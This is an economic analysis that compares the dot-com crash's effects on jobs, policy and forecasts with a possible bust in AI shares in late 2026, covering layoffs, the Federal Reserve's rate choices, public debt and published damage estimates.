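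Silicon Valley internet, telecom and data processing businesses that opened in 2000 started with 7,000 jobs and had fewer than 1,200 left in 2009, according to The Editor's Desk (2011), a Bureau of Labor Statistics publication. Unemployment also rose among US electrical engineers, from 1.3 percent in 2000 to 6.2 percent in 2003, and reached 9.0 percent among computer hardware engineers, according to *Engineering Unemployment Rate Still At Record Highs* (2004). The rate for electrical engineers fell at the end of 2003 even though no more of them had jobs. Their trade group attributed this to some of them changing professions or giving up looking for comparable work.

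### How many of the losses the crash caused

Manufacturing accounted for most of the fall in US employment, and its decline began before the crash. Manufacturing jobs fell from 17.6 million in 1998 to 17.3 million in 2000 and 14.5 million in 2003, according to the yearly averages in *Historical Employment*. They kept falling until 2007, while total employment grew by 7.6 million. A temporary slump in technology orders cannot explain such a long decline.

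Competition from China explains some of the job losses. Congress voted in 2000 to make low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, and China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, so the increase in competition coincided with the crash. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the United States lost 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs to Chinese imports between 1999 and 2011. If the losses were spread evenly over that period, about 500,000 to 600,000 of them occurred between 2000 and 2003.

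The attacks of September 2001 did the most damage to airlines and tourism. Air transportation lost 136,000 jobs between March 2001 and July 2003, about 5 percent of all jobs lost nationally, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2003). Airlines would probably have cut some of these jobs anyway, because companies were spending less on travel.

The million jobs lost in high-tech industries are the best starting point for measuring the crash's effect. They equal almost two-fifths of the 2.7 million, but the crash did not cause all of them. Mann and Luo also blame imports and outsourcing, and note that many companies had bought new computers early to prepare for the year 2000. But the figure leaves out restaurant workers and others who lost their jobs because technology workers and shareholders spent less. A reasonable guess is that the crash caused a third to a half of the 2.7 million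 job losses, though nobody has measured its share precisely.

### What happened to people who joined during the boom

Some workers who kept their jobs still lost income in the long run. In *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (2021), Hombert and Matray studied French records that link workers to their employers. A third of skilled people starting their careers in the late 1990s joined information and communication technology companies. At first they earned 5 percent more than similar people who started in other industries at the same time. Fifteen years later they earned 6 percent less.

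If that gap changed at a steady pace, technology workers fell behind after about seven years. Over the fifteen years, their early advantage made up for most of the later losses, leaving a total shortfall of less than a tenth of one year's pay. But if the 6 percent gap lasted another twenty years, they would lose more than a year's pay.

Hombert and Matray concluded that the gap arose because the workers' skills became outdated unusually fast. They found that it was not explained by less able people joining during the boom, job losses in the crash, or weak demand for technology services. In the latest version of their study, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026), they add that investors gave disproportionate amounts of money to the companies whose workers later lost the most productivity.

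If they are right, people who joined AI companies in the 2020s could face a similar loss even if AI shares recover. But France is an imperfect guide. Its laws make layoffs harder, so the crash itself may have hurt technology workers more in the United States.

### How many jobs an AI bust would threaten

AI companies employ few people for their market value, so most of the jobs at risk are at other companies. Cisco was worth about $550 billion at its peak in March 2000 and had about 34,000 employees, or $16 million per employee. Nvidia was worth almost $6 trillion in October 2026. Even if its workforce had grown from 36,000 at the start of 2025 to 50,000 by then, that would be nearly $120 million per employee.

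Official statistics do not count AI jobs separately, so the table below uses whole industries, with employment from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). It assumes that technology companies lose the same percentage of their jobs as those outside Silicon Valley did between 2000 and 2004. For construction, it assumes that data center building falls by a third.

| Group | Jobs in October 2026 | Assumed loss | Jobs lost |
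|---|---|---|---|
| Computer services, hosting and web companies | 3.0 million | 11–23% | 410,000 |
| Makers of chips, computers and communications equipment | 560,000 | 26–41% | 190,000 |
| Data center construction | 319,000 above trend | 33% | 110,000 |
| Jobs that depend on shareholders' spending | part of 159 million | 0.4–1.2% of all jobs | 0.6–1.9 million |

The construction figure is Goldman Sachs economists' estimate of how far employment in construction related to data centers had risen above its normal trend since 2022 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). It is not a count of people. Each job ends when the building is finished, so if companies started no new data centers, nearly all of this extra work would eventually disappear.

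The upper figure for shareholders' spending is based on the 1.2 percent cut in hours from the county comparison by Chodorow-Reich and his coauthors, which assumes no help from the central bank. The lower figure is based on households cutting spending by 1 cent, rather than 3.2 cents, for each dollar lost.

On these assumptions, a crash in AI shares would eliminate 1.3 to 2.6 million jobs, many of them in places like restaurants and shops. Restaurants and bars alone employ 12.4 million people, four times as many as the computer services group. The estimate for technology companies is probably too high, because they have not been hiring rapidly. Silicon Valley added about 172,000 high-tech jobs between 1995 and 2000, whereas US computer systems design and hosting companies cut about 52,000 jobs in the year to October 2026.

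Construction is more exposed to a sudden stop. Contractors that do specialized work, such as wiring and plumbing, on nonresidential buildings had less than 2 percent of US jobs but accounted for 11 percent of job growth in that year. Contractors that do the same kind of work on homes lost 36,000 jobs, so electricians who left data center projects could not count on finding work on new houses.

### Converting lost output into unemployment

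Economists often convert lost output into unemployment with a rule of thumb named after Arthur Okun, who published it in 1962. A common modern version is

change in unemployment rate = −0.5 × (GDP growth − normal growth)

Normal growth, the rate that keeps unemployment steady, roughly equals the growth of the labor force plus the growth of output per worker. If normal growth is 2 percent and GDP doesn't grow for a year, unemployment rises by 1 percentage point, or about 1.7 million people in 2026.

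In the reference scenario, households cut spending by 3.2 cents per dollar of lost wealth, or $830 billion in total, which equals 2.6 percent of GDP. By Okun's rule, this would raise unemployment by 1.3 percentage points, or 2.2 million people, close to the 1.9 million jobs in the table. The actual rise would be smaller than 2.2 million because some of the spending goes to imports.

The rule is easy to misuse because its result depends on what one assumes about normal growth over the period. Halving the 0.3 percent fall in GDP after 2000 gives a rise in unemployment of only 0.15 points, because this calculation ignores the growth that would normally have taken place. The actual rise was more than 2 points. Between the last quarter of 2000 and the second quarter of 2003, output grew by 3.7 percent in total, yet unemployment rose from 3.9 to 6.1 percent.

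| Assumed normal growth | Shortfall in output by mid-2003 | Rise in unemployment by Okun's rule | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.3% | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 3% a year | 3.7% | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 3.5% a year | 4.8% | 2.4 points | 2.2 points |

Output per hour was growing by more than 3 percent a year, so companies could meet rising demand with fewer workers, which made the recovery "jobless". Laurence Ball, Daniel Leigh and Prakash Loungani argued in *Okun's Law: Fit at 50?* (2017) that such recoveries do not break the rule. The table supports them in hindsight, since assuming high normal growth gives roughly the right rise in unemployment. But a forecaster in 2001 who assumed normal growth of 2 percent would have missed two-thirds of that rise.

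The same mistake is possible in 2026, because nobody knows how much AI will raise productivity. If AI lifted normal growth to 3.5 percent, a year without growth would raise unemployment by 1.75 points instead of 1. But the labor force shrank by 1 million in the year to November (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), which lowers normal growth. People who lose their jobs and stop looking for work also aren't counted as unemployed, so the unemployment rate could rise only modestly even after large job losses.

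### The November 2026 jobs report

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0 percent, because the labor force shrank by about 178,000. Restaurants, hotels and other leisure businesses lost 31,000 jobs, while manufacturing gained 13,000 and construction 8,000.

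Falling share prices are unlikely to have caused the job losses at restaurants and hotels, although these businesses depend on shareholders' spending. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and the worst week of the selloff began only on 16 November. The gap between the forecast and the result could also be chance, because the bureau treats monthly changes in total employment of less than about 122,000 as statistically insignificant.

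Economists read the report very differently. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because employers could find few idle people to hire. There was no sign of mass layoffs. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. But companies were hiring slowly, which is dangerous in a downturn. If monthly layoffs rose from 1 percent of jobs to 1.3 percent and hiring stayed the same, about 1.4 million more people would lose their jobs within three months.

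### Whether a bust would slow or speed up automation

AI may itself replace workers, a complication with no close equivalent in the dot-com crash. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or 0.3 percent of the 1.6 million layoffs US employers made in September 2026.

The count leaves out jobs that companies stop advertising and workers they do not replace. In June, Goldman's own model put the net loss in industries affected by AI at about 11,000 jobs a month. The count can also be too high, since a company may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway.

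The reasons companies give for job cuts also change quickly. Companies blamed AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm whose figures Lichtenberg reports. AI had not become less capable in the meantime. In a bust, companies would probably blame the economy, so the number of layoffs attributed to AI could fall even while automation sped up.

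A bust could slow automation by making AI more expensive. Investors were covering more than half of OpenAI's costs in the third quarter of 2026. Without their money, the company would have to raise prices or develop fewer new models. Some employers have also cut jobs to pay for AI, as Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas argued in April. Lower AI spending would reduce the need for such cuts.

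But Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman, found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady in good times, dropped in recessions, including that of 2001, and did not recover afterward. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that across 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, employment fell a further 4 percent over five years for each extra percentage point of national unemployment.

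*Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, 2020) reached a similar conclusion about US recessions. But *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, 2017) found no such pattern in 17 other developed countries. The US pattern may be due to American employers finding it easier to fire people, or to something other than technology.

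The political writer Richard Hanania, a skeptic about AI layoffs, argues that managers keep workers they could replace, partly because they like having people to supervise and feel bad about firing them. If so, a recession may bring more AI layoffs, because falling profits would give managers a reason to cut the workers they had kept.

A bust would probably speed up automation at first, since existing AI models would still work and owners of idle data centers would have good reason to rent them out cheaply. It might slow automation later because developers could no longer afford to build some new models.

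About 16.2 million Americans work in office and administrative support. If unemployment rose by 1.5 points and Briggs's pattern held for these workers, they would lose an extra 6 percent of their jobs, or nearly 1 million, over five years. Part of that loss would be the ordinary effect of a recession, not automation. According to Goldman research described in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026), even before any recession, workers displaced by AI were taking about five weeks longer to find a new job, and those aged 35 and older were suffering most.

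## How far policy can soften the blow

US output fell only slightly after the dot-com crash, partly because the government and the central bank spent three years fighting the slump. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5 percent to 1 percent, and the federal budget went from a large surplus to a deficit. As of December 2026, the Federal Reserve is preparing to raise rates and the government is deep in debt, so help after a fall in AI shares could come later and be smaller.

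### How policy adds to spending

The Federal Reserve sets a target for the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. When it lowers the target, other short-term rates follow within days. Mortgage and bond rates usually fall too, if investors expect the cut to last. More families can then afford houses and cars, companies can borrow more cheaply, and a weaker dollar helps exporters. Much of this takes time, and economists usually find that a cut has its largest effect on output one to two years later. A homeowner may refinance within two months, but a company may need a year to plan a new factory.

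A government can add to spending by buying more or by taxing less. If it sends a household $100 and the household spends $60, shops and their suppliers earn $60 and spend part of that. Some help needs no new law, because people who lose income owe less tax and people who lose their jobs can claim unemployment benefits. Anything more has to pass Congress, which can take longer than a recession lasts.

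### The response after 2000

The Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations* lists thirteen cuts between January 2001 and June 2003, eleven of them in 2001.

| Date | Federal funds rate | Stage of the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2000 | raised to 6.50% | two months after the Nasdaq's peak |
| 3 January 2001 | cut to 6.00% | two months before the recession |
| 27 June 2001 | cut to 3.75% | middle of the recession |
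| 17 September 2001 | cut to 3.00% | stock exchanges reopen after the attacks |
| 11 December 2001 | cut to 1.75% | a month after the recession ends |
| 6 November 2002 | cut to 1.25% | a month after shares reach their low |
| 25 June 2003 | cut to 1.00% | unemployment peaks |
| 30 June 2004 | raised to 1.25% | recovery under way |

The Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates almost ten months after the Nasdaq's peak but before the recession began, which was early by the usual standard. According to Bernanke (2010), in *Monetary Policy and the Housing Bubble*, it kept cutting after the recession ended because output was growing too slowly to bring unemployment down and because officials feared that the United States would slide into deflation, a general fall in prices, as Japan had. Bernanke was chairman of the Federal Reserve at the time of this account and had sat on its board during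 the last two cuts.

The interest rate cuts did little for the industries where the trouble had started. Business investment kept falling in 2002 despite low rates, because a telecom carrier with unused fiber has no reason to borrow to build more, however low the rate. The cuts supported the economy mainly by encouraging people to buy houses and cars.

The budget changed even more. S&P Global calculates that the primary balance, which is government revenue minus all spending except interest, went from a surplus of well over 5 percent of GDP in 2000 to a deficit of 1.6 percent in 2003. That is a swing of about seven percentage points, or $800 billion a year at 2003 GDP.

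Tax cuts helped soften the blow. George W. Bush had proposed the first one in December 1999, when shares were still rising and the budget was in surplus, so its good timing was mostly luck. He signed it in June 2001, and rebate checks went out between July and September. Johnson, Parker and Souleles (2006) found in *Household Expenditure and the Income Tax Rebates of 2001* that families spent about two-thirds of the rebates within six months. The second large cut followed in May 2003. McConnell, Peach and Al-Haschimi estimated in *After the Refinancing Boom* that it was worth about $130 billion to households over the following year.

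The rest of the swing came from higher spending, some of it on security and war, and from lower revenue. Taxes on capital gains fell from about $127 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002, according to the Treasury. This kind of revenue loss helps the economy much less than a rebate does, because an investor with no gains owes no tax on them but has no extra money to spend either.

The policy response was large compared with the losses it had to offset. The fall in business investment, plus the cut in consumption that share losses should eventually have caused, came to about 3.3 percent of GDP. If each dollar of the budget swing had added only 50 cents to spending, the swing would have offset all of that without lower interest rates. Nobody knows the true figure, and 50 cents may be too high because the swing included so much lost revenue.

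### Refinancing and home equity

Rates on new 30-year mortgages fell from more than 8.5 percent in May 2000 to about 5.2 percent in June 2003. On a $200,000 loan, this drop lowers the monthly payment from about $1,540 to $1,100. McConnell and colleagues report that homeowners refinanced $1.16 trillion of mortgages in 2001, $1.47 trillion in 2002 and an estimated $2.27 trillion in 2003.

The savings on interest were surprisingly small, at $13 billion, $17 billion and $31 billion in those three years. They also reduced the income of the investors who owned the old mortgages. Refinancing at a lower rate therefore added to total spending only if homeowners spent more of each dollar than those investors did.

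Borrowing against higher house prices mattered more. A family that owes $100,000 on a house now worth $200,000 can take out a new mortgage of $130,000, repay the old one and keep $30,000. By the second quarter of 2003, homeowners were withdrawing equity in this and other ways at an annual rate of $450 billion, or 5.6 percent of all after-tax income.

Greenspan and Kennedy (2007), in *Sources and Uses of Equity Extracted from Homes*, used household surveys to estimate what people did with the money they took out of their homes. Their broader measure of consumption includes home equity used to repay credit cards and similar debts, on the theory that those debts had paid for earlier purchases.

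| Year | Consumption paid for directly | Broader measure | Home improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $64 billion | $119 billion | $55 billion |
| 2001 | $79 billion | $141 billion | $72 billion |
| 2002 | $101 billion | $172 billion | $89 billion |
| 2003 | $134 billion | $227 billion | $116 billion |

The increase in home equity withdrawals since 2000 is a better guide to how much they supported spending than their level, because people withdrew equity during the boom too. Between 2000 and 2003, the yearly amount used for consumption and home improvements rose by $131 billion on the direct measure and $169 billion on the broader one, or 1.1 to 1.5 percent of GDP. These figures are upper limits because, as Greenspan and Kennedy warn, people might have bought the same things with savings or other loans.

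McConnell and colleagues suspected that many did. If home equity had paid for a spending spree, the saving rate should have dropped, but it held fairly steady in the two years to mid-2003, while consumption grew slightly more slowly than income. Borrowers seemed to be replacing expensive debt with cheap mortgages. But a study by Erik Hurst and Frank Stafford found that homeowners who were short of cash spent about two-thirds of each dollar they took out, while others spent none of it. If half of the spending was extra, home equity added somewhat more than half a percent of GDP by 2003. This estimate overlaps heavily with the earlier one for the effect of higher house prices on consumption, so the two should not be added together.

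In December 2002, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Refinancings May Drop as Interest Rates Start to Rise* that Goldman Sachs estimated home equity withdrawals had accounted for half the rise in household spending since 2000. But Greenspan and Kennedy's broader measure implies they accounted for less than a tenth.

### Whether low rates caused the crisis of 2008

House prices later collapsed and brought on the global financial crisis, in which US output fell by 4 percent. If the interest rate cuts that softened the dot-com crash also caused the housing bubble, then part of the damage from the later crisis counts as damage from the dot-com crash.

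John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, made the best-known case that they did. He had proposed a simple rule in 1993 for setting the federal funds rate:

rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below what the economy can sustain. If inflation is 2 percent and the output gap is minus 2 percent, the rule gives an interest rate of 3 percent.

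Taylor (2007), in *Housing and Monetary Policy*, compared the actual rate with a smoothed version of this rule and found that it was below the rule from the second quarter of 2002 until the third quarter of 2006. From data going back to 1959, he estimated that raising the rate by one percentage point lowers the number of new homes started by about 8 percent, after a delay. When he put the rule's higher rates into this model, most of the building boom disappeared. He argued that the bust would then have been milder too, because fast-rising house prices had hidden the risk in subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. While prices are rising, borrowers who cannot pay can sell at a profit, so few loans fail.

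Bernanke agreed that the rate had been about two percentage points below the standard rule on average, but thought the rule was a poor guide. It is based on current inflation, although a rate change takes a year or more to work. Energy prices pushed inflation up several times in those years, and forecasters correctly expected the effect to fade. When Bernanke used the forecasts made at the time, the rule gave rates close to the actual ones. He added that the standard version would have put the rate at 7 to 8 percent in the first three quarters of 2008, just before the worst of the financial crisis.

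He also doubted that slightly higher rates would have stopped home buyers. Federal Reserve staff estimated that following Taylor's rule would have added about $75 to the first monthly payment on a typical adjustable-rate mortgage. Borrowers could save far more with a loan that let them postpone repaying the principal, and lenders were offering such loans to people who could not afford them. Across 20 countries, differences in interest rate policy explained only about 5 percent of the variation in house price growth, while inflows of foreign money explained about 31 percent.

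Taylor answered in *The Fed and the Crisis* (2010) that researchers at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had found a statistically significant link between low interest rates and housing booms. He also pointed out that Bernanke had cited Frank Smets of the European Central Bank, among others, for the opposite view. But Smets and Marek Jarociński had concluded that monetary policy played an important part in the American housing boom.

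A later test partly supports each side. Horvath, Jawadi and Rothman (2024), in *Off-track monetary policy and housing*, found that the errors in the house-price part of Taylor's model followed a pattern, a sign that it was missing something. When they corrected this, the model no longer reproduced the boom. Then adding the interest rate and a measure of financial uncertainty to the house-price equation let the model reproduce both the boom and the bust. In this version, higher rates would have restrained home building at first, but housing starts would still have fallen by 26 percent from their peak, compared with 25 percent at the actual rates. House prices would have behaved much the same.

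The evidence suggests that low rates enlarged the building boom and that reckless lending did more to turn it into a financial crisis. The dot-com crash therefore does not account for most of the 2008 damage, but even a small share would matter. A tenth of the 4 percent fall in output is 0.4 percent, more than the entire fall in 2001. Taylor's criticism also does not apply to the eleven cuts of 2001, since the gap he identifies begins only in 2002. If he is right, the Federal Reserve could have fought the recession just as hard and avoided some of the later harm by raising rates sooner.

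### Interest rates in December 2026

The Federal Reserve raised its rate in September 2026 for the first time in three years, to between 3.75 and 4 percent, and traders think another quarter-point rise on 9 December is almost certain. Inflation on the Fed's preferred measure reached 3.8 percent in October, almost twice the 2 percent target, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Fed expected to raise rates as inflation bites*. The chairman, Kevin Warsh, has promised to bring inflation down.

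The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates by about 4 percentage points before reaching zero, compared with the 5.5 points it cut after 2000. It could then buy bonds to push down long-term rates, as it did after 2008. But it can do either only if inflation is low enough. Taylor's rule illustrates this constraint for a bust that leaves output 3 percent below its sustainable level.

| Situation | Inflation | Output gap | Rate by Taylor's rule |
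|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026, no bust | 3.8% | 0 | 6.7% |
| Bust, inflation does not fall | 3.8% | −3% | 5.2% |
| Bust, inflation falls partway | 2.5% | −3% | 3.25% |
| Bust, inflation falls below target | 1.5% | −3% | 1.75% |

The rate is already nearly three points too low by this rule. If inflation stayed at 3.8 percent, the rule would not justify a cut even in a serious bust. Few central bankers would follow it that strictly, and Bernanke's version would allow earlier cuts if the Federal Reserve expected inflation to fade. But officials who have missed their target for almost six years may be reluctant to rely on such a forecast. In January 2001, by contrast, the Federal Reserve could cut before the recession had started.

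### When a bust would lower inflation

Hürriyet Daily News attributes the high inflation to expensive energy caused by the Iran war, to President Trump's tariffs and to the AI investment boom. A fall in AI investment would remove the third cause fairly directly. Data center builders would compete less with everyone else for electricians, electricity and memory chips, so prices for these would rise more slowly or fall. Households whose portfolios had shrunk would also buy less, making it harder for shops to raise prices.

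A bust would do little about the other two pressures on prices, oil and tariffs. Xinhua reported that Brent crude, the main international oil price, was $91.63 a barrel on 4 December, and that reports of new attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz had pushed US oil up nearly 5 percent on 1 December. A recession would reduce demand for oil, but it would not make the strait safe. Tariffs raise prices whether or not AI shares fall, although their effect on inflation fades once prices have adjusted. In 2001, by contrast, oil was cheap, and S&P Global counts this among the reasons the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates so far.

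How much policy can help therefore depends heavily on what starts the bust. If shares fall because customers are paying less for AI than investors had hoped, the main shock is weaker demand, which lowers inflation and gives the Federal Reserve reason to cut interest rates. If investors sell because an oil shock has driven up inflation and bond yields, that same shock prevents policymakers from softening the bust.

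The autumn's markets look more like the first case. The yield on ten-year government bonds, which strongly influences mortgage rates, fell from above 5.30 percent on 1 October to 5.02 percent on 4 December while AI shares fell. On 4 December, traders also cut the number of further rate rises they expected in 2027 from three to two, but the weak jobs report released that morning probably explains part of the day's move.

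Yields might not keep falling. Vamvakidis and Wu note that central banks are reducing their bond holdings, which leaves governments more dependent on buyers who demand a good price. They also attribute part of the rise in yields to worries about public finances, which a recession would increase. Even if yields did fall, homeowners who took out low-rate mortgages during the pandemic would have little reason to refinance.

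### Public debt and help from China

The federal government's $34.9 trillion of debt is about 107 percent of GDP. In 2000 its debt to the public was about a third of GDP. Repeating the seven-point budget swing would now require about $2.3 trillion a year in extra borrowing, on top of a deficit that was already roughly 6 percent of GDP. At a yield of 5 percent, each year of such borrowing would add about $115 billion to the annual interest bill.

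High debt does not rule out a large response. Congress borrowed heavily in 2020, when the debt was already much higher than in 2000, but the government could then borrow for ten years at less than 1 percent. A fall in yields would restore some of that freedom. Each percentage point would eventually save the government about $350 billion a year, as it replaced old bonds with cheaper ones. But a large response can also push yields up. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, bond yields jumped, and it soon had to abandon most of the plan.

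S&P Global concluded in December 2025 that a crash as large as that of the early 2000s was less likely than it had been then, but that policymakers would probably find it harder to respond. It saw a significant risk that losses of output would be larger and more widespread. Its judgment about policymakers looks even stronger a year later, since inflation has risen and the Federal Reserve has started raising rates. Vamvakidis and Wu likewise think that policymakers have much less room to support the economy than in the past.

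Other countries may also get less help from China. Its economy grew by more than 8 percent in both 2000 and 2001 and by more than 10 percent from 2003, whereas S&P Global expects less than 5 percent a year for the rest of the 2020s. This slower growth still adds more to world growth, roughly 0.8 percentage points a year compared with 0.3, because China's share of world output has risen from about 4 percent in 2001 to about 17 percent now. But much of China's growth now comes from exports, and its trade surplus exceeded $1 trillion in 2025. A Taiwanese or German company that lost American orders could not count on Chinese customers to replace them.

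### Using 2001 in a forecast

Output fell 0.3 percent in 2001 despite support from rate cuts, tax cuts and rising house prices. Anyone who uses that figure to forecast the damage from a fall in AI shares is assuming that all of this support will come again.

The assumed policy response can easily matter more than the size of the crash. Suppose a fall in shares would reduce output by 3 percent if policymakers did nothing. A response that restored 2 percentage points would leave a loss of 1 percent. If it restored only 1 point, the loss would double to 2 percent.

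Forecasters can also overstate the damage by ignoring the policy response. The county comparison by Chodorow-Reich and his coauthors estimates what happens to jobs and pay if the Federal Reserve does nothing, and nobody expects that. Tax bills would also shrink and benefit payments would rise in any recession, even with inflation at 3.8 percent and a divided Congress. A forecast should give the loss without a response and the expected effect of the response as separate numbers, so that readers who expect less help from the Federal Reserve can change the second without recalculating the first.

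## Adding the channels up: damage forecasts and their record

Forecasters estimate the total damage from a fall in share prices by adding up the cuts in spending, investment and lending, then subtracting what policy is likely to restore. Several institutions have done this for AI shares. Forecasts made during the dot-com crash give some idea of how wrong such totals can be.

### Forecasts for 2001

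In November 2000 the Nasdaq Composite was roughly 40 percent below its peak, yet most economists still expected 2001 to be a good year. The average forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter, was for growth of slightly more than 3 percent. Official forecasters were also too optimistic.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome in current statistics |
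|---|---|---|
| IMF, September 2000 | US growth of 3.2% in 2001 | 1.0% |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters, November 2000 | US growth of slightly more than 3% in 2001 | 1.0% |
| Congressional Budget Office, January 2001 | US growth of 2.4% in 2001 and 3.4% in 2002 | 1.0% and 1.7% |
| Federal Reserve policymakers, February 2001 | Growth of 2–2.5% over the four quarters of 2001, unemployment of about 4.5% at the end | 0.2% and 5.5% |
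| Congressional Budget Office, January 2001 | Budget surplus of $313 billion in fiscal 2002 | Deficit of $158 billion |

The forecasters saw a slowdown coming, but they expected it to end soon. According to the minutes of the Federal Reserve's December 2000 meeting, its staff predicted slow growth, partly because companies were working off unsold goods, and then a gradual recovery. A slump caused by unsold goods usually ends within a few quarters, when shops and factories run low and have to reorder. Telecom carriers with years' worth of unused fiber did not have to reorder. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, made a larger forecasting error for 2002 than for 2001.

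In February 2001, participants in the Philadelphia survey put the chance that GDP would shrink in the next quarter at 32 percent. The recession began a month later, but GDP grew in the quarter they were asked about, so a forecaster could have answered the question correctly and still missed the recession.

The CBO also projected budget surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion from 2002 to 2011, but the government ran deficits of about $6.1 trillion. New laws, which the CBO does not try to predict, explain roughly 70 percent of the difference, because Congress cut taxes and paid for two wars. In 2002, however, weak revenue did more than new laws to turn the surplus into a deficit.

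These errors were typical. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined 153 recessions in 63 countries and found that private forecasters had predicted only five of them by April of the year before the recession. Forecasters can also be too gloomy after a crash. Many cut their predictions for 1988 after share prices collapsed in October 1987, but the US economy grew by about 4 percent that year.

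Most forecasters again expect growth in 2027. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports an October prediction of 2.3 percent growth for the United States. Goldman Sachs expects 2.7 percent and the average forecaster 2.2 percent, according to *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026). A Federal Reserve Bank of New York model gives a 12.4 percent chance of a recession before October 2027.

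That model uses the gap between long-term and short-term government bond yields. Long-term yields fell below short-term ones in the summer of 2000, which was a good warning. They were below again from late 2022 to late 2024, but no recession followed. In 2026 worries about public debt may be holding long-term yields up, which would make the recession risk look lower than it is.

Even short-range forecasts change a lot. In September the OECD expected the world economy to grow by 2.9 percent in 2026. By December, with the year nearly over, it expected 3.2 percent, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). That revision is almost as large as the effect the IMF expects from a moderate fall in AI shares.

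### Published estimates of an AI bust

The IMF made its estimate, a loss of 0.4 percent of global growth, in October 2025. A few months later it judged that US shares were overvalued by only about half as much as in the dot-com boom. It still thought a modest correction could hurt consumption badly, because the US stock market was worth 226 percent of the country's yearly output, up from 132 percent in 2001. Comparing with 2001 somewhat exaggerates the change, because much of the crash had already happened by the end of that year. The ratio was about 150 percent at the end of 1999.

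In an October 2025 essay for The Economist, Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and formerly the IMF's second-in-command, estimated the damage from a fall in share prices as large as the dot-com crash. American households would lose more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. US consumption growth would drop by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by 2 points, before counting any fall in investment. Consumption was about $21 trillion a year at the time, so her estimates imply that households would cut spending by about 3.7 cents for each dollar lost, slightly more than the county comparison found.

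The OECD's newest scenario combines an AI-driven stock market crash with persistently high energy prices. Global growth would be 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028, according to The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026). These totals don't separate the effect of the crash from that of energy prices.

In a harsher Bloomberg scenario, described in 第一财经's *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？OECD这么估算* (2026), US shares fall by 20 percent, uncertainty rises sharply, companies pay more to borrow, and data center investment stops for a time. Bloomberg analyst Ana Galvao said this would cut global GDP by 1.3 percent, or about $1.6 trillion, in the first year and almost halt US growth. The loss could be larger if banks ran into trouble.

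The rating agency Fitch went further in September 2026. It thought a sharp fall in shares and a pullback in AI investment could cause a US recession and push global growth below 1 percent in 2027, according to Times of Oman's *AI-driven market correction could push US into recession, global growth below 1%* (2026).

The consulting firm Capital Economics has published what it expects to happen, while the others describe what might happen. It expects the S&P 500 to end 2027 about 17 percent below its October 2026 peak (Ma 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). It also expects AI investment to slow in 2027, then fall in 2028 and drag GDP down.

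The Bank of England said in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and Andersson and colleagues at the European Central Bank expect a correction, but neither estimated how much output would be lost.

| Estimate | Fall in shares | What it includes | Policy response | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | "Moderate", AI shares | Share prices, tighter credit | Not stated | One year | Global growth 0.4% lower |
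| Gopinath, October 2025 | As in the dot-com crash | US household spending | None counted | Not stated | US GDP growth 2 points lower |
| Fitch, September 2026 | "Sharp" | Share prices, AI investment | Not stated | 2027 | Possible US recession, global growth below 1% |
| OECD, December 2026 | Not stated | Share prices, risk premiums, energy prices | Not stated | 2027 and 2028 | Global growth 0.7 and 0.6 points lower |
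| Bloomberg, December 2026 | 20%, US shares | Share prices, uncertainty, credit, data center pause | Not stated | First year | Global GDP 1.3% lower |

"Not stated" means not stated in the IMF's short summary or, for the other scenarios, in press accounts. The missing policy assumption is a serious problem for readers because a different assumption can easily change the forecast loss by half.

The results also use different measures. The OECD's figures are changes in growth rates, so the losses accumulate from one year to the next. If world output starts at 100 and grows by 3.3 percent a year, as the OECD expects, it reaches 106.7 after two years. If it instead grows by 2.6 and then 2.7 percent, it reaches 105.4, which is about 1.3 percent lower. The OECD's two-year loss is therefore about as large as Bloomberg's first-year loss, although the OECD's first-year reduction in growth, 0.7, looks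 much smaller than Bloomberg's 1.3.

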